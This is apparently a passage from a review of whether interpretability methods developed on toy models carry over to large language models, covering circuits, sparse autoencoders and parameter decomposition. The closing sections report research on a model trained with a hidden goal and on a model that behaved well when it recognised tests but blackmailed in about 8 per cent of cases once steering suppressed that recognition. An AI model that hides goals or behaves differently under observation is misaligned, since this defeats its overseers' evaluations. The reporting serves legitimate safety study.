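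*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in three larger models. One was a standard model with about 3 billion weights, and the other two reused layers, either by copying them during training or by running the same layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed learning from examples more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the older measure. The two models that reused layers depended more on induction heads than the standard one did. How far a toy mechanism transfers can therefore depend on a model's design as well as its size.

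Induction heads and function-vector heads may also be related. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help models learn the more complex function-vector heads. They suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training.

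Todd and colleagues found that the function-vector heads with the most effect attended to the answers in the examples, much as an induction head would. But several of these heads didn't show the usual pattern on repeated random tokens, so they don't meet the original hypothesis's definition of an induction head. One could still defend the hypothesis by widening the definition to include them. Induction heads would then account for more of in-context learning, but the circuit from the two-layer model would explain less of how they work.

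Induction heads therefore meet the first two conditions in many language models, at least if similar behaviour is enough to count as the same mechanism. They meet the third for continuing repeated sequences, but in models with more than a billion weights they do not meet it for learning a new task from examples.

### Addition on several circles at once

The small transformer that learned modular addition placed numbers around circles and added their angles. Circles could also help a language model with ordinary addition. Although ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, the last digit repeats every 10 numbers, and odd and even numbers alternate.

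*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou et al., 2024) studied a version of GPT-2 with extra training on addition. The model represented numbers with *Fourier features*, which are waves that repeat at regular intervals. According to a short summary of the paper in *Close enough?* (2026), the MLPs used slow waves to estimate the size of the answer, and the attention layers used fast waves for modular arithmetic, such as finding the last digit.

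Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for similar features in three general-purpose models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They proposed that each model represents a number *a* with a straight line and four circles, a shape they call a generalised *helix*. The line holds *a* itself. For each circle, the model stores:

cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*)

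The period *T* is how far one has to count to go once round the circle, and it is 2, 5, 10 or 100. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on every circle. For 36 + 59:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
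| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The straight line can then separate 95 from 195. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, so using several circles helps prevent near misses, as in the toy network.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum and inserted activations that represented a number from another sum. They then measured how much this raised the score of the other sum's answer. The complete activations raised it by 8.34 at the best layer. A reconstruction from the helix, which uses nine values, raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. A general-purpose nine-value summary of the activations raised it by 6.13. The helix evidently captures most of what GPT-J uses from each number when it adds.

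The helix was less complete for some other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it raised the score by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the complete activations and 6.65 for the general-purpose summary. The model's representation of numbers therefore seems to have some structure that the helix leaves out.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models. They concluded that the models choose the answer with the most support from many neurons, each applying a simple rule of thumb, rather than using a general algorithm or memorised answers.

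One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, those numbers include the right answer, 158. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raised those of numbers between 140 and 165, 158 would be the only number whose score all three raised.

Nikankin and colleagues found that a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs kept 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by its score for the right answer. The circuit contains much of the network, so this is less impressive than it sounds. It is more informative that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5 per cent of that layer's neurons, were enough for high performance. The researchers matched 91 per cent of these neurons to at least one type of rule, but by a fairly loose standard.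 A neuron qualified if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those the rule covered.

### Do the accounts of addition conflict?

Some of the conflict arises because the two accounts describe different parts of the same calculation. The helix describes how the model represents numbers, and the rules describe what single neurons do with them. A neuron that reads a particular direction on the circle with period 10 responds to answers with a particular last digit, so it seems to follow a rule of thumb. A neuron that reads the straight line responds to a range of answers.

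Accounts differ on whether these findings reflect a single algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models use the Clock algorithm, as the toy transformer did. In GPT-J, a few attention heads move the two numbers to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for their sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. At some layers, a nine-value helix for the sum described the activations better than a 27-value general-purpose summary.

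This shows that GPT-J represents the sum as a helix, but it doesn't show how GPT-J computes it. The Pizza networks also placed numbers on circles, but they computed the sum by a different method from the Clock. A large set of rules of thumb could in principle produce the helix too. Kantamneni and Tegmark also used helices to describe the input to individual neurons, which is better evidence about the method. Still, the evidence that language models place numbers on circles is stronger than the evidence that they use the Clock.

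Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a combination of these ideas in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit from 6 and 9. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95. The two paths resemble the split between slow and fast waves in GPT-2, and the last-digit path looks much like a lookup table. However, when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the usual school method of carrying the 1.

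All four accounts agree that the model combines approximate information about the answer's size with exact information about its digits, and circles are a natural way to represent the digits. The toy network also gave Kantamneni and Tegmark a specific hypothesis to test, the Clock. Casper's critics had expected toy models to help in this way, although the hypothesis still needs better evidence.

More recent work suggests that circles don't always appear. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models from scratch on addition and found that whether circles formed depended on how the models split numbers into tokens. If an answer takes several tokens, the model has to calculate each one modulo 1,000, which encourages circular representations. If the whole answer fits in one token, several strategies work, and whether circles appear depends on the training method.

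*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tested the comparison on modular tasks. For instance, the month six months after August is 8 + 6 − 12 = 2, or February. The toy network's method would use a circle with 12 positions, but Llama used the same base-10 features that it uses for ordinary addition. When the researchers altered these features, the model's answers changed accordingly. So the toy network's general approach transferred, but Llama solved a modular problem by reusing ordinary addition.

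These results support the first two conditions fairly well for circular representations, but nobody has yet shown that the toy algorithm accounts for most of addition in a language model. Both sets of experiments on GPT-J used only sums the model got right, so they don't explain why it gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. Most of the evidence also concerns numbers that fit in a single token. Longer numbers bring further problems, such as passing a carry from one token to the next. *Close enough?* cites evidence that noise in this step can cause an off-by-one error in a ten-digit sum.

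### From GPT-2 to Chinchilla

Researchers have also looked for circuits directly in language models, beginning with narrow tasks. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the milk to" with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Their explanation involved 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others direct attention away from that name, and a final group copies "Mary" to the output.

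Induction heads were one of the seven groups, and they helped to detect the repeated name. The toy mechanism was therefore one component of a longer procedure. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one. The researchers also found backup heads that took over when they removed the heads that normally copy the name. The simple account of an induction head doesn't include these backups, which make ablations harder to interpret.

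A year later, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. The paper examined how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified that answer, but did not try to explain how it identifies the answer.

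The methods for finding important components worked well at this scale, and they led to a small set of attention heads and MLPs. Understanding those components was harder. Some heads attended to the correct letter, apparently because they represented its place in the list, such as "second item". This partly explained the heads' behavior on questions with the usual letters A to D, but it explained less when the answers were labeled with random letters.

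The two studies suggest that finding a circuit scales better than explaining it. A computer can rank components by their effect in a model of any size, but people still have to work out what each one represents. Chinchilla's heads performed a task that takes only a few lines of code to program, yet the researchers could only partly explain how the heads did it.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku used features instead of whole heads and MLPs. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how features affect one another, and the final answer, on a single prompt. To build one, researchers first train a *transcoder*, a second network that imitates an MLP but uses features that people can more easily interpret. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the calculation then works:

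1. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active.
2. Hold each attention pattern fixed at its value on this prompt, along with the other non-linear steps. The effects of features on one another are then simple sums.
3. Multiply the activation of each feature by the weight of its connection to each later feature. An activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 give an effect of 1.5.
4. Remove the connections with very small effects.
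5. Ask people to interpret and group the features that remain.

Each graph explains the model's response to only one prompt, so to find a general rule, researchers have to compare graphs for different prompts and check their conclusions by changing features in the original model. The transcoders only approximate the MLPs, so the graphs include extra nodes for the difference.

Holding attention patterns fixed leaves out some of what researchers learned from toy models. For "blue fox ran blue", a graph made this way could show that information from the earlier "fox" led to the prediction of "fox" as the next word. But it wouldn't show why an induction head attended to "fox", which is the central part of the induction mechanism.

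Anthropic reported that these graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and even then a graph captured only a fraction of the model's calculation. The quarter figure is useful given Casper's complaint about hand-picked tasks, but it is generous because the researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying.

Anthropic also said that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work. If every attempt takes three hours and one in four succeeds, each satisfying explanation requires 12 hours of work. Explaining 1,000 prompts would then take one person about six years of full-time work.

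Computers now do their part of the job quickly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that the calculation takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion weights, and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. It saves time and memory by including only the 7,500 most influential features, which is still far too many for a person to study individually. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, which extends the method to models that process images, human experts still work out the final circuit. *ADAG* (2026) tries to automate this step by using software to group and describe the features, and applies the method to models with 8 and 32 billion weights. If such descriptions prove reliable, each prompt could take much less work to analyze.

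Some mechanisms may not exist in small models. Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming poem, it often chooses the rhyming word before it starts the line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* concludes that this kind of planning emerges as models get larger. Researchers who studied only the smallest models could correctly explain how those models write and still miss the planning in larger ones.

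## Do methods developed on toy models work on real ones?

Several methods first tried on toy models now run on language models with billions of weights. Their results are harder to check there, because researchers know the right answer in advance only in toy models. The sparse autoencoder, which grew out of a toy model of superposition, has the longest record of these methods.

### Three features in two dimensions

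Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted to know whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They used the toy model from the first section, which restores a list of features *x* from a shorter list *h*:

h = Wx  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is 0 with probability *S*, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error over many inputs, with each feature weighted by its importance *I*:

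L = Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

Each column of *W* is the direction that stands for one feature. With three equally important, equally sparse features and two dimensions, the best way to store all three is to point their directions 120 degrees apart, like the corners of a triangle. How much one feature disturbs another depends on the angle between them, and here it is cos 120°, or −0.5. If the offsets *b* are zero and each feature that is present has the value 1, the model restores the following:

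| Features present | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| The first two | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When only one feature is present, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the model makes no error. Without the ReLU, the two values of −0.5 would remain. Elhage and colleagues showed that a model without a ReLU never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

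The triangle fails when features occur together, so it pays only if they are rare. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess the average value of the third. For features that are either 0 or 1, the average errors are:

| Chance that each feature is present | Error with the triangle | Error with one feature dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.090 |
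| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

The triangle is the better choice when each feature is present less than a third of the time. Many features of real text, such as references to Martin Luther King, are far rarer than that.

Trained models behaved as this reasoning suggests. A model with two dimensions for five features of varying importance kept only the two most important when all five were common. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the model kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. The arrangement changed suddenly as the features became rarer. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the neat geometry would.

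Others have kept working on the same model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all the features equally important and distinguishes a phase in which the model represents only some of them from one in which it represents them all. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that changing weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, is a good way to control how much superposition a toy model has.

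Networks can also compute with overlapping features. A network needs two neurons to calculate the absolute value of one number exactly, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Elhage and colleagues gave 100 numbers to a network with 40 neurons. When non-zero numbers were rare enough, the network calculated the absolute values of more than 40 of them, with some errors.

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes three ways to deal with superposition: train models that don't have it, find the feature directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combine the two. According to the paper, the first would probably make models perform much worse. It describes the second as a fairly standard *sparse coding* problem, but a huge engineering task in a large model.

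### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. An encoder reads a model's activations *a* at one point in the network and works out how active each dictionary feature is, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

z = ReLU(E(a − c) + d)  â = Dz + c

Here *E* and *D* are tables of weights, *c* and *d* are lists of offsets, *z* holds the activity of each feature, and *â* is the reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

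L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ

The number *λ* sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Without the penalty, a large dictionary could reconstruct the activations perfectly by mixing many directions that mean nothing individually. With it, the autoencoder does best by accounting for each activation with a few directions, which should exist if the network uses superposition. For the triangle, a dictionary of three directions would describe any single feature with one active entry, whereas the original two dimensions would often need two.

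The penalty also makes the recovered feature values too small. If one feature has a true value of 1 and the dictionary contains the right direction, the autoencoder minimises (1 − *z*)² + *λz*, where *z* is its estimate of that value. The best *z* is 1 − *λ*/2, which is 0.9 when *λ* is 0.2. A common fix is to drop the penalty and keep only the *k* most active features, as *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) does for a transformer trained on neuroscience data.

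### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP. The features they found were much easier to interpret than the neurons. One of them seemed to represent God, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) made a similar case.

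In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a model people were using for real work. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, describes features for immunology, coding errors and the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic released a version of Claude with the bridge feature added to its internal representation of every word. This version brought up the bridge whatever users asked, which showed that the feature could influence what the model wrote.

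It took 20 months to get from the toy model to Claude 3 Sonnet. Collecting enough activations is no longer a serious obstacle either. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight model. Casper complained in 2023 that toy work showed no clear trend towards competitive engineering. Sparse autoencoders are the best counterexample on scale, though an engineer would want more from a tool than the ability to run on a large model.

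### What the features leave out

One way to test an autoencoder is to replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an autoencoder with 16 million features for one layer of GPT-4. With its reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after 10 per cent of its training computation. What the reconstructions leave out might be noise, or it might contain features too rare for the autoencoder to have learned. Olah, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, has suggested that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

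A larger dictionary reconstructs more of the model's activations but creates another problem, *feature splitting*. A single feature for punctuation in a small dictionary may become separate features for commas, full stops and brackets in a larger one. Each may be easy to interpret, but the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the model.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with S" and another, at right angles to it, for "snake". On the word "snake", an accurate description would give both an activity of 1, for a penalty of 2*λ*. But a single dictionary direction halfway between them, with an activity of √2, would reconstruct the activations equally well for a penalty of only 1.41*λ*, so training favours the combined feature. The "starts with S" feature is then inactive on "snake", and someone who uses it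 to find words beginning with S will miss this one without warning. Keeping only the *k* most active features doesn't help, because merging two features frees a place for another.

Both problems undermine the main hope Elhage and colleagues had for solving superposition, which was that listing every feature in a model would let researchers begin to rule out certain harmful circuits. A list can't support that conclusion if it changes with the size of the dictionary and its entries have unmarked exceptions.

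Work on large models confirmed that the features were less tidy than they had seemed. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different results from the same model, and a "God" feature might respond to any vaguely religious text or to text with no obvious connection to God. Researchers have changed the method in response. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), for example, argues for networks that imitate what a layer does over ones that only reconstruct its activations.

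### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A more basic doubt concerns how researchers judge features. A dictionary can have millions of entries, so researchers often have a language model describe a feature from the texts that activate it, then use the description to predict which other texts will activate it. If the predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

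Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that automated interpretability scores did not distinguish them from trained models. They first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but later changed the title to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), which presents the result as a limitation of the scores.

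A network with random weights still gives the same token the same starting activations, and its later layers scramble this information without destroying it. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for the word "dog" in such a network, and the description "the word dog" will predict very well when it activates. The feature is real, but it comes from the text, not from anything the network learned. When a description of a feature in a trained model scores highly, the cause could be the same.

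Researchers can run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model and count only the results that go beyond what they find there. They can also change a feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the feature's description predicts. Boosting the bridge feature in Claude was a test of this second kind, and an untrained network could not have passed it because it has no knowledge of bridges. But one successful test doesn't show that the descriptions of millions of other features are accurate, and nobody has tested most of them this way.

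### Was superposition the right diagnosis?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that superposition had not caused the confusing neurons that started this line of work. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers had taken as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata's explanation, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, is that both contain a pointed, V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation.

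A neuron can start with one concept and acquire related ones during training, a pattern Cammarata calls *recursive generalisation*. One language neuron, for example, responds first to "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself".

He backs the argument with two counts:

- In GPT-2 XL, he now thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In 2023, he and his colleagues at OpenAI had managed to interpret only 1.7 per cent of the model's neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.
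- In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs.

With a sample of 500, chance would shift the first figure by only about four percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. Nanda thinks Cammarata defines it too loosely and says several of the examples still look like mixtures to him. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the reactions, warns against reading the figures as a rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent, because they aren't comparable. Cammarata calls the language-model audit preliminary and hasn't yet published a technical paper.

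The counts are also compatible with some superposition. In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues often saw neurons with a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for others. The strongest activations of such a neuron all indicate its primary feature, so it appears to have one main function, although its weaker activations reflect a mixture of features. An audit of each neuron's main function would therefore miss the superposition.

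If Cammarata is right, researchers could learn more from plain neurons than they expected, and the toy model would have led many of them to look for a more complicated solution than they needed. Nanda's other worry, that knowing part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete understanding, would remain. A neuron's smaller uses may matter more in combination than alone.

### Superposition and entanglement

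Casper also complained that this work repeated older research under new names. In the fifth post of his series, he pointed out that Bengio and colleagues had described *entangled* representations in 2012, and a large literature on disentangling them had followed. Arora and colleagues had used the words "polysemous" and "superposition" for word embeddings in 2016. Casper thought the researchers who later used these terms in AI safety had engaged too little with that literature, although he considered *Toy Models of Superposition* much more thorough than earlier papers. He believed the separate vocabularies had isolated two groups working on the same problem, and said the difference had confused him.

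Commenters defended the separate work. One said that groups often study the same idea under different names and that their slightly different perspectives can be useful. This commenter also noted that Casper had not pointed to an older paper that made the same arguments and ran very similar experiments. Another argued that people never absorb everything they read, so restating an idea in new terms can lead them to conclusions they had missed. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive but saw no evidence that it had been in this case.

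Entanglement and superposition overlap but are not identical. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents two features, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so the features are entangled. But the directions are at right angles, so a rotation can separate them. No rotation can separate features in superposition, such as three features in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also note that disentanglement research often assumes a few important factors, such as an object's orientation, whereas superposition involves a very large number of rare ones.

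The toy model therefore added an account of when a network will store more features than it has dimensions. Casper's advice to read the older literature was still good, because sparse coding, the basis of the sparse autoencoder, came from 1990s vision research, which Elhage and colleagues cited.

### Training a model to be readable

The opposite strategy is to build a model that people can read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to zero by keeping only the largest ones in each weight matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the network.

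The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could still do the task with every other part held at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted equally well overall.

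One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. An early MLP turns the opening mark into two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. Its sign determines which mark the model writes.

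In another task, the model has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. This explanation predicts that the model will mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because extra text lowers the average. If each open bracket adds 1, two brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 20 tokens average 0.1, the same as one in 10. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

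That is a strong result for research on simplified models, because studying a readable network revealed an unexpected fault in ordinary ones. Casper's worry about hand-picked tasks still applies. Gao and colleagues analysed only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. Each took about a day. They also acknowledge that holding parts of the network at their average values is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require a form of causal scrubbing.

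*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

### The price of sparsity and the bridge back

Elhage and colleagues expected models without superposition to perform much worse for their size, and weight-sparse models have needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

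They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained a sparse model alongside *bridges*, which translate activations between the two models before every attention layer and MLP. They trained the sparse model to match the ordinary one at each stage, so that a calculation could start in one model and finish in the other.

To test the bridges between the sparse model and the ordinary one, the researchers gave the ordinary model text that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to indicate a single one, and carried that change across the bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. In a second test, they tried to make it end the line "return True" with a colon, as it would end "while True", but the effect was weaker.

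These results suggest that the two models represent the type of quotation mark in corresponding ways. They are weaker evidence that the ordinary model uses the same circuit, because one representation can feed many calculations. Both tests also used models with only four layers. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3 and look for the same patterns in larger ordinary models. Alternatively, they hope to train a bridged model only on a narrow, important kind of behaviour.

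### Taking the weights apart

*Parameter decomposition* splits up a network's weights, whereas sparse autoencoders describe its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version and tested it on toy models, including the toy model of superposition. Researchers know what such models should contain, so they could check whether the method found it.

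In the current version, each table of weights *W* becomes a sum of very simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how strongly one direction, *V*, is present in the activations and writes a proportional amount of another direction, *U*. There can be more pieces than the table has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The pieces should add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

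The two-neuron network that finds the larger of two numbers shows what "need" means. Suppose one piece holds the weights into the first neuron, 1 and −1. For the pair (7, 4), removing this piece changes the answer from 7 to 4, so the network needs it. For (2, 9), the first neuron is already off, so weakening or removing the piece doesn't change the answer.

The network should give the same answer when *any* combination of unneeded pieces is missing. Otherwise, two pieces that cancel out, like the neurons in the third section that added and subtracted 5, would both seem unneeded because removing them together does no harm. There are too many combinations to try, so Bushnaq and colleagues search for the most damaging ones and train the decomposition to withstand them.

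Researchers have quickly extended the method to larger models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation enough to make it practical for somewhat larger models. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), Christensen and Smith recovered the expected two-step circuit from a toy model with an induction head, then found pieces of GPT-2 small that dealt with golf and basketball. Bushnaq and colleagues next decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text.

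They left out the embedding and unembedding, which hold more than half of the 67 million weights. They then measured how well the pieces predicted text, and at what point in its training the original model had predicted equally well:

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
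| Unneeded pieces removed | 2.94 | 12% |

The small gap in loss matters because a model improves very slowly late in training. Removing the unneeded pieces typically lowers the right token's probability by about a fifth, which is enough to undo most of the training. Even so, 12 per cent for a whole stack of layers compares well with the 10 per cent for one layer of GPT-4, though the comparison is very rough because GPT-4 is so much larger.

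The pieces withstood only limited attempts to break them. The model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure after a 20-step search for a damaging combination, and by more than 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack. But their case for the method depends on the decomposition surviving damaging combinations, and a longer search could still find ones that ruin the model.

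Parameter decomposition has two advantages over earlier methods. Bushnaq and colleagues found less feature splitting than with transcoders, and they could explain some of what attention layers do, including calculations spread over several heads, which attribution graphs leave out. Parameter decomposition achieved a better trade-off between simplicity and accuracy than transcoders trained in their usual way, but not when both methods had the same training objective.

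In a post narrated on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The largest model anyone appears to have tried it on is Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as the researchers' own model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) trained decompositions on Qwen-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small, but its experiment on a whole model used GPT-2 small, the smallest of the three.

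The method may also have a limit that doesn't show up in toy models. It separates two mechanisms by relying on inputs that need one and not the other. A participant in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* pointed out that it would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token. Researchers can design a toy model so that each mechanism is often inactive, but some of the most general mechanisms in a language model may always be active.

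## Has understanding small mechanisms made AI systems safer?

Working with a model's internals has helped at least one AI company assess a model before release. Research on small models contributed to that only indirectly, and nobody has shown that it did more for safety than other research would have done. Arguments about interpretability often mix up three claims:

- Interpretability helps safety. The evidence would be a safety problem that someone found or fixed by looking inside a model.
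- Some of that help comes from work on small models. The evidence would be a method or idea that researchers took from a toy model and would probably not have had otherwise.
- Work on small models is a good way to improve safety. It would have to help safety more than it helps people build more powerful AI, and more than other safety research would for the same effort.

In his 2023 exchange with a critic, Casper accepted that toy problems might bring unforeseen benefits. He doubted that those benefits would favour safety.

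### Searching for a planted goal

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published an *auditing game*. They gave a language model a hidden goal through further training, and other researchers tried to discover it. Unlike a real audit, the game had a known right answer. The researchers investigating the model also had not chosen the problem themselves, which avoided a weakness Casper had seen in earlier work.

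Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) lists extracting a hidden goal among the things sparse autoencoders are useful for. This is the most direct route from a toy model (the toy model of superposition) to a safety result.

It is less clear that the auditors needed them. Google DeepMind points out that researchers in the game received a dataset that included a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents, which came from the training that had planted the goal. Some solutions therefore amounted to a clever search of the data. A developer whose model had picked up a bad goal by accident might have no such documents.

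Later experiments used AI agents as auditors and compared 13 sets of tools. The most successful agents tested the model from outside, using a second model to generate many different prompts. Interpretability tools helped less overall. They were useful on models that had learned their hidden behaviour from made-up documents, but not on models that had learned it from example conversations.

A real audit would also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose a method finds the hidden goal in 90 per cent of models that have one, but also reports one in 10 per cent of models that don't. If 10 models in 1,000 have a hidden goal, the method would flag 9 of them along with 99 models that don't have one, so only one alarm in 12 would be correct. A game in which every model has a planted goal can't measure the false alarm rate.

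### A safety test that stopped working

Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, shortly before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. According to Google DeepMind, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. The score was therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

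A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic responded with a *steering vector*, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. One can make such a vector from a pair of prompts that differ in the relevant respect, here whether the situation looks like a test:

v = a(looks like a test) − a(looks real)

a′ = a − s*v*

Here *a* is the model's activations and *s* is the steering strength. When the team subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the model misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases.

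The true rate could be higher, because steering only partly removed the problem, or lower, because the vector might carry some other concept that causes bad behaviour by itself. Google DeepMind raises the second possibility but thinks it unlikely. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but not all of them made it resort to blackmail. The measured rate therefore depends on which vector the researchers choose, and choosing the one that produces the most blackmail would bias the result. The experiment does show that a score of 0 per cent was not a safe basis for judging the model.

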